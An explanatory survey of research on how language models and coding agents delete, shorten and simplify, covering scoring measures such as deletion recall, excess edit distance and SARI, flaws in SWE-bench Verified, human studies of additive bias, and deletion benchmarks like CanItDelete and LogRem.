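# How well language models delete, shorten and simplify

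## What counts as a reductive task and how removal is scored

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text or code in response to instructions. People mostly judge these models by what they produce, but much ordinary work consists of removing things or leaving them alone. For example, an editor may cut a report to half its length, or a programmer may read a bug report, find that a colleague has already fixed the bug, and close the report without changing the code.

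A reductive task is one whose correct result removes material or adds none. There are four kinds: deleting code or text that should no longer be there; shortening or simplifying, which means saying the same thing in fewer or plainer words; minimal editing, which means fixing a problem with the smallest change that works; and changing nothing when nothing is wrong.

Researchers study these tasks partly because they suspect that models have an additive bias, a tendency to add rather than remove when removing would work as well or better. Testing for this bias requires a way to score removal, which is difficult because no single number measures three different kinds of error. A model can leave in material that had to go (incomplete deletion), remove material that had to stay (over-deletion), or complete the task but change more than it requires, whether by adding, rewriting or removing (over-editing).

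### Patches, agents and tests

Most of the evidence comes from software, where every change leaves an exact record. A codebase is a set of files, and a patch lists the lines removed and added to turn one version of it into another. A rewritten line appears in a patch as one removal and one addition. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. A test is a short program that runs part of the codebase and fails if an error occurs or the result is wrong. A test suite is a collection of tests.

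Tests are better at catching missing additions than leftover code. If a task calls for a new function and the model doesn't add it, the test that uses it fails. But leftover code that never runs, or that runs without affecting any tested result, doesn't make any test fail.

Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, describe a real repair in which the developer deleted an obsolete assignment. A model given the same bug report kept the assignment but put it under an "else", so that it no longer ran in the reported case. Both patches pass the same tests. The researchers took 34 repair tasks in which deletion made up at least a quarter of the developer's patch, and wrote an extra check for each. The check reads the source file without running the program, and fails if a particular piece of code is still there. Of 136 attempts by four models, 86 (63.2%)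 passed the original tests, but only 57 (41.9%) also passed the new check. About a third of the attempts that passed the original tests had therefore kept code that the developer removed. The tests do have this gap, but the proportion will not hold for repairs in general, because these tasks were unusually heavy on deletion.

Tasks can be built so that leftover code does break tests. *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) put old code back into newer versions of a project and kept only the cases where at least one test file then failed. It still measured deletion separately, because an agent can get the tests passing again without removing all the restored code.

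### SWE-bench Verified and its faults

Much of the research on removal in code uses one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Its 500 tasks come from real issues (bug reports and requests) in 12 open-source Python projects. Each task includes the text of the issue, the codebase before the fix, and the patch the project's developers adopted. It also includes tests that fail before the fix and pass after it, and tests that pass both before and after, which check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The model gets the issue and the old codebase but not the tests, and it resolves the task only if every test passes after its changes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the set as a human-checked subset of an older benchmark. Engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the older problems, with three people checking each one, and rejected most of them.

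In February 2026, OpenAI said it no longer reported scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

One problem with SWE-bench Verified is that some of its tasks are faulty. Engineers audited 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts each, and found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a specific implementation detail, such as a function name that the issue never mentioned. In 18.8%, they covered features outside the description. About 82 of the audited tasks were therefore faulty, which is at least 16% of the full set. The research organisation Epoch AI had earlier estimated the share at 5% to 10%, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

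The other reason is contamination, since models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the developer's fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks.

For studies of removal, memorized patches are probably a worse problem than over-strict tests. Over-strict tests reject good patches, which lowers scores but does little harm to a study that only looks at patches that passed. A model that has memorized the developer's patch will tend to delete the same lines as the developer, and so look better at deleting than it is. One of the fixes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could recall for OpenAI's auditors, including the comment in the code, consists entirely of deleted lines.

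The February complaints did not include tests too lax to catch an incomplete change, the flaw that would matter most here. A later audit of SWE-bench Pro, the successor OpenAI had recommended, did find such tests. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Human reviewers identified thin test coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark.

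### A human's edit as the reference

Since passing tests settle so little, researchers compare the model's patch with something else. The obvious candidate is what a human did. Let $G$ be the set of lines that the developer's patch deletes and $M$ the set that the model's patch deletes. Then

$$\text{deletion recall} = \frac{|G \cap M|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{deletion precision} = \frac{|G \cap M|}{|M|}.$$

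Suppose the developer removed 4 lines, and the model removed 3 of those and 1 other. Recall, the share of the developer's deletions that the model also made, is 3/4 = 0.75. Precision, the share of the model's deletions that match the developer's, is also 3/4 = 0.75. Neither number is much use alone. For example, a model that deletes all 200 lines of a file containing those 4 has perfect recall but a precision of 0.02.

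Ebrahimi and colleagues count a match only if the model deletes the line at the same place in the same file, so deleting identical text elsewhere does not count. They exclude lines that the developer moved within a function. They also average over tasks rather than lines, so a task with one deleted line has the same weight as a task with twenty. Yuan and colleagues report "deletion coverage", which is recall calculated without blank lines.

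Some of the deletions this measure treats as correct may be optional, because developers tidy up code while fixing bugs and many bugs have more than one sound fix. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a model that keeps a line the developer deleted may have found another valid fix. Low recall on a single task therefore means very little. Low recall across hundreds of tasks and several models is better evidence that models tend to keep existing code, but it doesn't show how many of the retained lines had to be deleted.

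When a task involves only deletion, most of this ambiguity disappears and the scoring can be stricter. In their deletion-only tasks, Ebrahimi and colleagues accept an answer only if it removes all of the target and leaves the rest of the program intact. Commenting out the target does not count, and neither does deleting the wrong copy of a repeated line.

### An injected fault with a known reversal

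Another approach is to break working code. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) took short, correct Python functions and made one or two small changes to each, for example to a comparison or the bounds of a list slice. They kept the damaged version only if it failed its tests. Because they made the changes themselves, they know that undoing them is a small repair that works.

They measure the size of an edit in tokens, the units of code such as names, operators and brackets. The Levenshtein distance between two pieces of code is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer piece gives a normalized distance $d$. With $C$ for the corrupted function, $G$ now for the known repair and $M$ for the model's output,

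$$\text{excess edit distance} = d(M, C) - d(G, C).$$

If a 50-token function needs a 1-token fix, the known repair has a distance of 1/50 = 0.02. If the model returns an 80-token function at an edit distance of 32, its distance is 32/80 = 0.40, and the excess is 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38. A model that made only the 1-token fix would have an excess of zero.

People's judgments agree fairly well with this number. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs, and in 94.8% of the cases with a clear majority, they found the repair with the smaller excess easier to review. The measure also produces false alarms. The researchers inspected 100 repairs with a large excess and, of those they could decide on, judged that 82.3% contained unnecessary edits and the rest were legitimate alternative fixes. The known repair is also not always the smallest possible one. In the team's later training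 experiments, 8.5% of the correct repairs to unfamiliar kinds of fault changed fewer tokens than the known repair, which made their excess negative.

The bigger limitation is that the faults are artificial. The functions average about ten executable lines, half of the repairs change a single token, and none touches more than two lines. Real bugs spread across files, and nobody knows their smallest fix in advance. The distance also counts insertions and deletions alike, so a high excess shows that the model over-edited but not that it *added* too much. Checking for that requires looking at the edits themselves or using a second measure. Zhu and colleagues use added cognitive complexity, which rises with extra branches and nesting.

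### Undoing a patch block by block

The remaining measure for edits doesn't require a reference solution. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) take a patch that passes its tests and split it into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. They undo one block, leave the others in place and run the tests again. If a test now fails, the block was needed; otherwise it was unnecessary, at least for passing the tests.

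$$\text{necessity precision} = \frac{\text{number of needed blocks}}{\text{number of blocks in the patch}}$$

If a patch has 5 blocks and 4 of them turn out to be needed, its necessity precision is 4/5 = 0.8.

This score depends on the tests, which have gaps. Goel and colleagues measured those gaps by grading human developers in the same way. By the tests alone, 434 of 1,317 blocks of code in the developers' own patches (33%) were unneeded. The team then had a language model write small scripts that call the changed code and print what it returns, with and without the block. Undoing the block changed the program's behaviour in 363 of the 432 cases they could try. Counting those blocks as needed cuts the unneeded share to about 5% of all blocks, or 3% when averaged across patches. This stronger check favours developers because it treats whatever their version does as correct. Still, it is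 hard to believe that a third of what experienced maintainers write is superfluous, so a raw count of "unneeded" blocks is best read as an upper limit. Comparing agents with developers under the same tests is safer than reading either figure alone.

The way necessity precision is calculated leaves two more problems undetected. First, a patch with only one block scores a perfect 1 however many unnecessary changes the block contains, because undoing it brings the original bug back. A sixty-line rewrite of a one-line bug can therefore score 1 if the sixty lines are contiguous, even though its excess edit distance would be large. Second, the score covers only changes the agent made, so it doesn't penalize a missed deletion. An agent's necessity precision can be 1 while its deletion recall is 0.

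A necessity precision of 1 means that undoing any single block makes a test fail, a property computer scientists call 1-minimality. The patch may still be larger than necessary, because blocks can depend on each other. For example, one block might remove an old helper function while another rewrites the line that called it. If only the rewrite is undone, the program calls a function that no longer exists. If only the removal is undone, the new line could clash with the old helper. Each block is needed given the other, yet the program might work with neither. By contrast, if two blocks each fix the same bug, undoing either one changes nothing, so both look unneeded even though one of them has to stay.

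Finding the smallest possible patch requires searching through combinations of edits, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Researchers use 1-minimality instead because checking it takes only one test run per block.

### When the right patch is empty

None of these measures suits a task in which nothing needs changing. With no reference deletions, recall is zero divided by zero. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, score such tasks by abstention, meaning that the agent submits no substantive change. They ignore edits to comments, documentation and tests, and check whether anything is left:

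$$\text{abstention rate} = \frac{\text{number of attempts with no substantive change}}{\text{number of attempts}}$$

Abstaining is correct when the researchers have applied the developer's fix before giving the agent the old bug report, but incorrect when the bug is still there or an earlier patch fixed only part of it. An agent that never did anything would have a perfect correct-abstention rate, so the rate should be reported alongside results from tasks that require a change. Scoring abstention is about as clear-cut as scoring gets, because the right answer is known to be no change, but one stray line of code counts the same as a rewritten module.

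### Shortened and simplified text

Unlike code, prose can't be checked with a test suite. The crudest measure of removal is the compression ratio, which *Evaluating Small Decoder-Only Language Models for Grammar Correction and Text Simplification* (2026) defines as the length of the output in words divided by the length of the input. A 30-word sentence cut to 18 words has a ratio of 0.6, and a ratio above 1 means the model made the text longer. Some researchers count characters instead, as in *Unsupervised Sentence Simplification via Dependency Parsing* (2022), so ratios from different papers are not always comparable. Both versions measure how much text was removed, but not whether the right words were removed.

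Ordinary similarity scores are unreliable for comparing a model's output with a human's version when most of the text should stay the same. Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Excision Score* that the shared text outweighs the edit in these scores. They cite an earlier benchmark for updating facts in a document, where copying the old text without any updates scored 77.4 on ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap.

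SARI, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2016, deals with this by looking at three texts together: the input, the output and one or more human references. It scores added, kept and deleted words separately:

$$\text{SARI} = \frac{1}{3}\left(F_{\text{add}} + F_{\text{keep}} + P_{\text{del}}\right)$$

$F$ is the F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. $P_{\text{del}}$ is only precision, the share of the words deleted by the model that the reference also lacks. The full measure calculates these scores for single words and for runs of two, three and four words, and averages the results.

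*SiTSE* (2024) explains that deletion gets no recall term because deleting too much hurts readability far more than deleting too little. That choice may make sense for readers, but it makes it harder to tell from the score whether models delete enough. For example, the input might be "the physician was extremely tired", the reference "the doctor was tired" and the output "the doctor was extremely tired". If we count only single words, $F_{\text{add}}$ is 1 because the model correctly added "doctor". $F_{\text{keep}}$ is 0.86 because the model kept four words where the reference kept three. $P_{\text{del}}$ is 1 because the model correctly deleted "physician", even though it should have deleted "extremely" too. The score is 0.95. If deletion also had an F1 score, that part would drop to 0.67 and the total to 0.84.

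Both versions are in use. *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification* (2023) uses the F1 score for all three operations and finds that even this variant gives a high score for cutting the last 20% of words from every sentence, because doing so balances keeping and deleting.

Papers also disagree about the SARI score of a model that returns its input unchanged. Gruzinov and colleagues put it at up to one third, all of it from the "keep" part. *Discourse-Aware Text Simplification* (2023), writing about systems that only split sentences, treats deletion precision as typically high when a system deletes nothing, which would make the total higher. The difference depends on how one scores zero correct deletions out of zero. Gruzinov and colleagues propose removing whatever the input, output and reference have in common and computing SARI on the rest, which gives an unchanged input a score of zero.

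## Choice experiments: do people and models add when removing would work?

The idea of an additive bias comes from psychology. In 2021 Gabrielle Adams, Benjamin Converse, Andrew Hales and Leidy Klotz published *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* in Nature. They had asked people to improve or repair things, including Lego structures, essays, recipes, travel plans and miniature golf holes, and recorded who added and who removed. In one task, people made a pattern of coloured squares symmetrical. Of 94 people, 73 added squares, 18 removed squares and 3 kept the number the same, according to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*. The team also sorted 651 suggestions sent to an incoming university president. Only 11% proposed getting rid of an existing rule, practice or programme, according to Scientific American's *Our Brain Typically Overlooks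 This Brilliant Problem-Solving Strategy*.

These counts don't show why people added. Someone might think of removing a piece and still prefer to add one because it feels safer. To find out, the team built a Lego tower with a roof that rested on a single block at one corner, and asked people to make the roof stable. Participants earned a dollar, less 10 cents for every brick they added. The cheapest solution was to remove the single block so that the roof sat flat on the wide pillar below. Of the 98 people told only what adding would cost, 40 (41%) removed the block, compared with 60 of the 99 (61%) who were also told that removing was free.

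People learned nothing new from the reminder, since both groups knew removing was free when the team quizzed them, as Adams explains in UVA Today's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving, New UVA Study Finds That Less Is More*. If people had considered removing the block and decided against it, the reminder should have made little difference. Still, 39 of the people who got the reminder did not remove the block, so overlooking the option is probably not the whole explanation.

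Two other experiments used grids on which removing squares was the more efficient solution. People who had three practice runs removed squares more often than people who had only one attempt. People who had to track numbers on a screen at the same time removed squares less often. The team concluded that additions come to mind first and that people often settle on one before they think of removing anything. The only good exceptions they found were cases where people tended to remove something plainly out of place, such as liver in a grilled cheese sandwich.

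### Objections and replications

Fischer, Winter and colleagues argue in *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions* (2021) that the materials pushed people to add. The instructions said "add or subtract" but never "subtract or add", and the Lego group without the reminder was told about adding but not removing. The grids started with 63% white squares and 37% green, which left more room to add green than to remove it. In ordinary English, even supposedly neutral verbs such as "change" are associated more with adding than with removing, a pattern that *More is better* (2023) also documents. Fischer and colleagues concede that the grid's colours cannot explain why distracted people added even more.

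Attempts to repeat the findings have had mixed results. In a 2022 replication by Fillon and colleagues, people came up with 1,155 additive ideas and 297 subtractive ones. FORRT's replication database entry *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* records it as a success.

Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, found less evidence of a bias toward adding. They gave the Lego task and a set of grids to 55 adults in Sweden and the United States. On the neutral grids, adults added and removed about equally. On the Lego task, a bias appeared only when the researchers counted people who both added and removed bricks as adders. Swedish adults were more likely to remove than American adults. On the grids, Swedish children aged 9 and 10 added more than adults did. Whether "add" or "take away" came first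 in the Lego instructions made no difference, which counts against one of Fischer's objections. But the instructions always mentioned taking away, and asked people to use as few bricks or moves as possible. Every participant therefore had the kind of reminder that raised removal in the original experiment, so we would expect a weaker bias.

*Subtract to solve* (Neroni, 2025) reports a pilot in which 59 Italian students worked on a grid where removing took fewer clicks than adding. In the control group, 55% still mostly added, compared with 37% of students who had first practised on five similar grids. With about 20 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance.

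People seem to overlook removal in some circumstances, but how often they do so depends on the task and the instructions. The same is true of the models that researchers later tested on versions of these tasks.

### Puzzles, recipes and summaries for 2024 models

In *More is More*, Santagata and De Nobili (2024) tested several models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. They usually sent each prompt 1,000 times to a model that had no memory of its earlier answers, and they discarded answers that were wrong or broke the rules.

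One task was to turn the letters "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing one letter. Adding gives "abba" and removing gives "bb". Llama 3.1 405B gave "abba" in 97.85% of its accepted answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo in 99.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 100%. The researchers reversed "add or remove" in half of the prompts, so word order doesn't explain the preference for adding. A likelier explanation is that "abba" is a common example of a palindrome and the name of a famous band. When the letters were "abab", Llama added a letter in only 67% of its answers, but Claude still always added one.

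In another task, the model had to make two Lego towers, of five and four bricks, the same height "using the fewest number of pieces". GPT-3.5 Turbo added a brick in 76.38% of its valid answers, but only 635 of its 1,000 answers were valid. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mathstral, a small model for mathematics, added a brick every time, while Llama 3.1 70B removed one in 98.1% of its answers. The prompt is ambiguous. The two solutions are equally good if "pieces" means bricks handled, but removing is better if it means bricks added.

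In a third task, each model had to suggest one of the four basic operations for two random numbers. Every model picked addition or multiplication more often than subtraction or division. There was no problem to solve, so their choices are poor evidence of anything except which words the models favour.

The recipe experiments are more informative. When a ham and cheese sandwich included banana, chocolate or pineapple, Llama 3.1 70B removed it every time and added nothing. Claude mostly did the same. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always removed it too, but in 45% to 74% of its answers, depending on the ingredient, it also added something else. Like the people in the original study, the models had little trouble removing something obviously wrong.

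The models were less likely to remove things when the only problem was that there were too many. Santagata and De Nobili asked for any changes needed to improve a soup, and lengthened its list of ingredients from 5 to 50. With five ingredients, nearly every answer only added, which is sensible for a broth with carrots and peas. With 50, answers that only added fell to 27.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2.5% for Claude and zero for Llama, but answers that only removed reached just 37.6%, 10.7% and 28.9%. The rest did both. These categories ignore quantity, so an answer that cut ten ingredients and added one counts as doing both. Even so, it is odd that most answers from each model added something new to a 50-ingredient soup.

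The last task was the closest to ordinary work. Each model summarized an encyclopedia text about the Roman Empire, then edited the summary to improve it. GPT-3.5 Turbo shortened its own summary in 98.4% of cases, but a summary presented as someone else's in only 61.6%. Claude shortened about 60% of both kinds. Only Mistral 7B, a small model, tended to lengthen the summaries, doing so for 59.4% of its own and 75.1% of the others.

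For all of these results, the researchers told the models to imagine being "a regular person" answering questions for a scientific study. The models may therefore have been imitating people rather than editing as they would by default. The results also reveal little about how the models would respond to a different prompt, because even a thousand answers to one prompt precisely measure only the response to that prompt.

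### People and GPT-4 on the same tasks

In *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction on additive and subtractive solution strategies*, Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026) dropped the persona and gave people and models the same tasks. In the first study, 588 people added in 57% of their answers, and GPT-4 added in 71% of its 680 answers. In the second, 751 people added in 54% of their answers, and GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, added in 96% of its 1,080 answers.

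The experiments also varied whether adding took more work than removing. In the grid task, people and models described in writing how to make a four-by-four pattern of filled and empty fields symmetrical with as few switches as possible. Some patterns took the same number of switches whether one filled or emptied fields, while others took fewer if one emptied them. In the summary task, they edited the summary of a newspaper article to a length outside a banned range. In the equal version, the range ran from 12 words below the original length to 12 above it. In the other version, cutting 6 words was enough to get outside the range, but lengthening the summary required adding at least 18.

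| Task | Who answered | Added when both routes cost the same | Added when removing was cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, first study | People | 65.7% | 29.2% |
| Grid, first study | GPT-4 | 54.1% | 69.4% |
| Summary, first study | People | 57.5% | 39.3% |
| Summary, first study | GPT-4 | 77.6% | 90.6% |
| Grid, second study | People | 69.1% | 40.3% |
| Grid, second study | GPT-4o | 95.6% | 96.3% |
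| Summary, second study | People | 62.5% | 49.6% |
| Summary, second study | GPT-4o | 98.9% | 94.1% |

People removed more often when removing took less effort than adding. GPT-4 did the opposite on both tasks. The difference in effort had no effect on GPT-4o's choices on the grids and only a slight effect on the summaries, where it added almost every time in either case.

The wording of the instruction mattered for summaries but made no significant difference on the grids. In the first study, GPT-4 lengthened 76.5% of summaries when told to "edit" and 96.5% when told to "improve". People lengthened 65.1% and 73.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The second study compared "change" with "improve" and repeated the verb four times. People lengthened 48.3% of summaries with "change" and 62.7% with "improve", while GPT-4o lengthened 93.3% and 99.6%. Part of the apparent preference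 for adding therefore comes from how people and models interpret "improve", and a user who says "improve this" may well want something added.

More seriously, the models mostly failed the tasks. GPT-4 described a correct solution to the grid in 8 of 340 answers. GPT-4o met the length rule for summaries in 20 of 540 answers (3.7%), while 74% of people in the same study met it. Nearly all of GPT-4o's summaries got longer, so most must have grown by too few words to leave the banned range. Uhler and colleagues suspect that the models struggled with the negative wording of the rule. A summary that gets a few words longer and still breaks the rule is weak evidence that the model chose between adding and removing.

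The best evidence in either study that a model added when removing would have been better comes from the grids in the second study. Besides describing its changes in words, GPT-4o usually drew the finished grid, and 354 of its 540 drawings were symmetrical. Of these, 95.2% had more filled fields than the original, compared with 46.7% of people's correct answers. When removing took fewer switches, GPT-4o still added in 164 of 173 correct grids (94.8%), and people in 40 of 140 (28.6%). Removing was the better choice in these cases because the instructions asked for as few switches as possible. The instructions also mentioned emptying a field first and filling one second, so their wording did not obviously favour adding.

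Even this result rests on a few small patterns, all of which GPT-4o saw as text. Uhler and colleagues note that the patterns had unequal numbers of filled and empty fields, which may have encouraged adding. The comparison with people is also less reliable than the sample sizes suggest. In the second study, Uhler and colleagues kept only 309 of the 772 people who did the grid task, mostly because many answers left the number of filled fields unchanged or described no usable solution. Because they excluded answers that left the number unchanged, the experiments cannot show how often a model would rewrite something at the same length or leave it alone.

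### From puzzles to real work

All the models in these two studies came out in 2024 or earlier. Nobody appears to have published a repeat on models from 2025 or 2026, so the percentages may not describe the models people use now. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, whereas Santagata and De Nobili usually required a one-sentence answer. People removed more when they had practice and less when they were distracted, so time to reason may also help models remove more, but neither study tested this.

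We also have little reason to think that a model's choice on a puzzle predicts how it will edit a document or a program. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always added a letter to "abb", but it also almost always shortened its own summaries. Llama 3.1 70B removed a brick from the taller tower but added ingredients to a soup that already had many. If a model's preference can reverse between two short prompts, its score on either is a poor guide to a third task, especially one that takes hours.

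The puzzles also leave out much of what makes removal difficult in practice. It's easy to see what will happen if you take a brick off a tower of five. A programmer who wants to delete a function has to find out what else uses it, and a mistake may break something in another file. A model could add too much in a puzzle and still delete code correctly when told which code to delete. It could also pass every puzzle and leave obsolete code in place because it never checked whether anything still needed it.

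## Benchmarks that ask for a deletion within one file

The simplest test of deletion in real code is to give a model one file, tell it what to delete, and check the result. Ebrahimi and colleagues built such a benchmark, CanItDelete, because the bug repairs they had studied mix deletion with other work, which makes a missed deletion hard to interpret. The correct answer in each task only removes lines, all from the file the model receives.

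### Two hundred difficult deletions

The team searched the histories of the 100 most popular active projects in each of Python and JavaScript. They found 79,074 cases in which a developer's commit (a saved set of changes) removed lines from a file and added none to it. They then ranked the cases by the length of the file ($L$), the number of deleted lines ($C$) and the number of separate places the developer cut ($H$). Each case's score is the average of its percentiles on the three:

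$$d = \frac{p_L + p_C + p_H}{3}$$

For example, a case at the 90th percentile for length, the 96th for deleted lines and the 99th for separate cuts scores 0.95. The team took at most one file from each commit and kept the 200 highest-scoring cases. The median task requires deleting 34 lines in 4 separate places from a 1,551-line file, and every task requires at least 3 separate cuts.

For each task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol saw the file and the developer's change, then wrote a request. The median request was eight words long. A language model and then the researchers checked that each request covered every deletion and that someone who had only the file could find all the places to cut.

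A program, rather than a model, grades each answer by checking that all of the target is gone and the rest is intact, ignoring differences in spacing and ordinary comments. An answer fails if it comments the target out, puts it under a condition that is never true, or places it after an early exit from the function.

### What the models got wrong

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the twelve models tested, solving 79.0% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 74.0%, a gap of ten tasks that could easily be due to chance. The best four models with downloadable weights scored between 65% and 67%, and the weakest, Qwen3-30B, scored 18.0%. There were 9 tasks that every model solved and 19 that none did.

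In 69.8% of all failures, the model left some of the target in the file. In the rest, it removed the whole target but also made an invalid edit, usually by deleting something that had to stay. The 69.8% figure mostly reflects weak models, because the five lowest scorers account for about 60% of the failures.

Roughly a quarter of the failures that Ebrahimi and colleagues report are "add-and-retain", in which the model adds code and leaves the target in place. They call this the dominant kind of failure, although partial removal and over-deletion each make up roughly a quarter too. Add-and-retain most resembles an additive bias, but it makes up only 12% of Claude Opus 4.8's failures, while 40% are partial removals. A partial removal that leaves in one of four scattered pieces of code may just be an oversight.

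OpenAI's newer models left fewer deletions incomplete but made more invalid edits. GPT-4.1 left some of the target in place in 114 tasks, GPT-5 in about 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 20. Invalid edits after complete removal rose from 14 to about 27 and then 32. The researchers describe this as exchanging one failure for another, but GPT-5.6 Sol had 94 fewer incomplete deletions than GPT-4.1 and only 18 more invalid edits, so it solved 76 more tasks.

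GPT-5.6 Sol also had more chances to make an invalid edit than GPT-4.1, because it removed the whole target in 180 tasks, compared with 86 for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.6 Sol made an invalid edit in 18% of those tasks, and GPT-4.1 did so in 16% of its 86. OpenAI's models therefore got much better at finding everything that had to be deleted, but apparently no better at leaving the rest of the file unchanged. Claude Opus 4.8 made an invalid edit in only about 9% of the tasks in which it removed the whole target.

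### Four levels of help

To find out why models fail, the team gave five models the same tasks with increasing amounts of help, each level adding to the one before.

The lowest level was the plain request. The second also told the model to remove the target completely, without guards, fallbacks, replacement code or other workarounds. This should help a model that doesn't realize the user wants the code gone altogether. The third named the functions or regions involved, which should help a model that can't find the right places. The last marked the exact lines to delete and told the model to preserve everything else. A model that fails even then has trouble making the edit itself.

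| Model | Plain request | Deletion instruction | Region pointer | Exact lines | Still incomplete with exact lines | Invalid edit with exact lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 79.8% | 82.7% | 97.7% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.5% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 87.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.0% | 67.0% | 68.5% | 85.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.0% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 80.5% | 3.0% | 16.5% |
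| Qwen3-235B | 25.0% | 27.5% | 27.0% | 56.5% | 17.5% | 26.0% |

The first four percentage columns show success rates. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 cover only 173 tasks because technical failures at the provider left no usable answers for the rest.

The deletion instruction changed success by at most 2.5 percentage points (five of 200 tasks) in either direction. Naming the regions helped GLM-5.2 somewhat but made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Only giving the exact lines helped every model, raising success by 6.5 to 31.5 points over the plain request. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack knowledge of where a deletion should stop.

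This is some evidence against the idea that models fail at deletion because they are biased toward adding. If that were the cause, a ban on workarounds should have made a difference. But the plain request already asked for a deletion, so the ban may have added little information. The experiment also doesn't test what models do when the request doesn't mention deletion, as most bug reports don't.

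GPT-5.6 Sol was the exception, still failing 39 of the 200 tasks (19.5%) with the exact lines marked. Incomplete deletions fell from 20 to 6, but invalid edits rose from 32 to 33 because the model deleted beyond the marked lines or added code. Some of this may have been tidying, such as removing an import that was no longer used. A reviewer might welcome that in ordinary work, but the instructions were to leave all unmarked text alone.

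Qwen3-235B also made more invalid edits when given the exact lines to delete, 52 instead of 41. But it removed the whole target in 165 tasks instead of 91, so the share of those tasks with an invalid edit fell from 45% to 32%. Even with the exact lines, it left some of the target in place in 35 tasks.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The benchmark is meant as a stress test, not a sample of what programmers do, and its tasks were chosen because they were long and scattered. Claude Opus 4.8's score of 79% therefore doesn't mean that it gets a fifth of everyday deletions wrong. The benchmark also covers only two languages.

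A more serious worry is that eight words may not be enough to specify which 34 lines to delete. If a request is unclear about this, marking the exact lines will help even a model that understands code well. The checks on the requests reduce this risk but can't rule it out, because the researchers who made the final check had seen the answers. It would be useful to know how often programmers given only the file and the request would delete the same lines.

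GPT-5.6 Sol may have had an advantage because it wrote the requests, but it scored below Claude Opus 4.8. Contamination may also have raised every model's score, because the tasks come from very popular public projects.

No CanItDelete scores appear to exist for models newer than these, possibly because the team was withholding the benchmark until a conference or journal accepted the paper. The nearest result for a newer model comes from RepoClean, the benchmark of restored old code, on which Yuan and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model resolved fewer tasks as the number of lines to delete grew. But those tasks run across whole projects, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do on a single file with a clear request.

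### Removing logging code

In CanItDelete, someone has already decided what to delete. *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of that decision to the model. It studies logging code, which records what a program is doing so that developers can find faults later. Too much logging can slow a program down and make the useful messages hard to find.

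The researchers collected 14,931 changes to logging code in Python and Java projects. Most modified existing code, but 3,427 added logging and 1,564 removed it, so people's logging also tends to grow. One of the removals was in vLLM, a program for running language models. Its developers noticed that it still logged users' requests after someone had switched that off, so they deleted two statements that ignored the setting and kept the other logging.

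After checking the removals by hand, the team turned 387 of them into a dataset called LogRem. Developers deleted only log statements in 279 tasks and removed supporting code, such as imports and configuration, in 49. In the other 59, they replaced logging with something else, such as raising an error, so those tasks aren't pure deletions.

The agent received one source file and a description of the purpose of the change. The description included an instruction to delete at least one piece of logging code, but did not specify which piece or how many. The team tested eight combinations of agent and model, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

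Between 95.6% and 100% of the outputs were valid code. But only 26.1% to 35.9% removed exactly the same logging code as the developer, and only 11.1% to 19.6% did so without changing anything unrelated.

In 64.9% of tasks, Claude Code removed logging that the developer had kept, and in 41.1% it kept logging that the developer had removed. In about a third of the tasks it did both. It made 726 extra removals in total and missed 357. Codex was more cautious, with 291 extra removals and 514 missed ones. Like Claude Code, the other six combinations all removed too much logging more often than they removed too little.

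This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in CanItDelete, where most failures left something in. The difference probably comes from the instructions, which told the agents in LogRem that some logging had to go but not how much, and so encouraged them to keep cutting. A general reluctance to delete would not explain the hundreds of extra deletions in LogRem.

The results also depended on the kind of task. The table gives averages over the eight combinations.

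| What the developer did | Deletion recall | Deletion precision | Removed the same logging code | Changed nothing unrelated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted log statements | 65.8% | 51.2% | 28.7% | 52.0% | 19.4% |
| Removed supporting code | 79.9% | 92.1% | 62.8% | 25.5% | 11.7% |
| Replaced logging | 39.1% | 34.9% | 14.8% | 43.6% | 5.9% |

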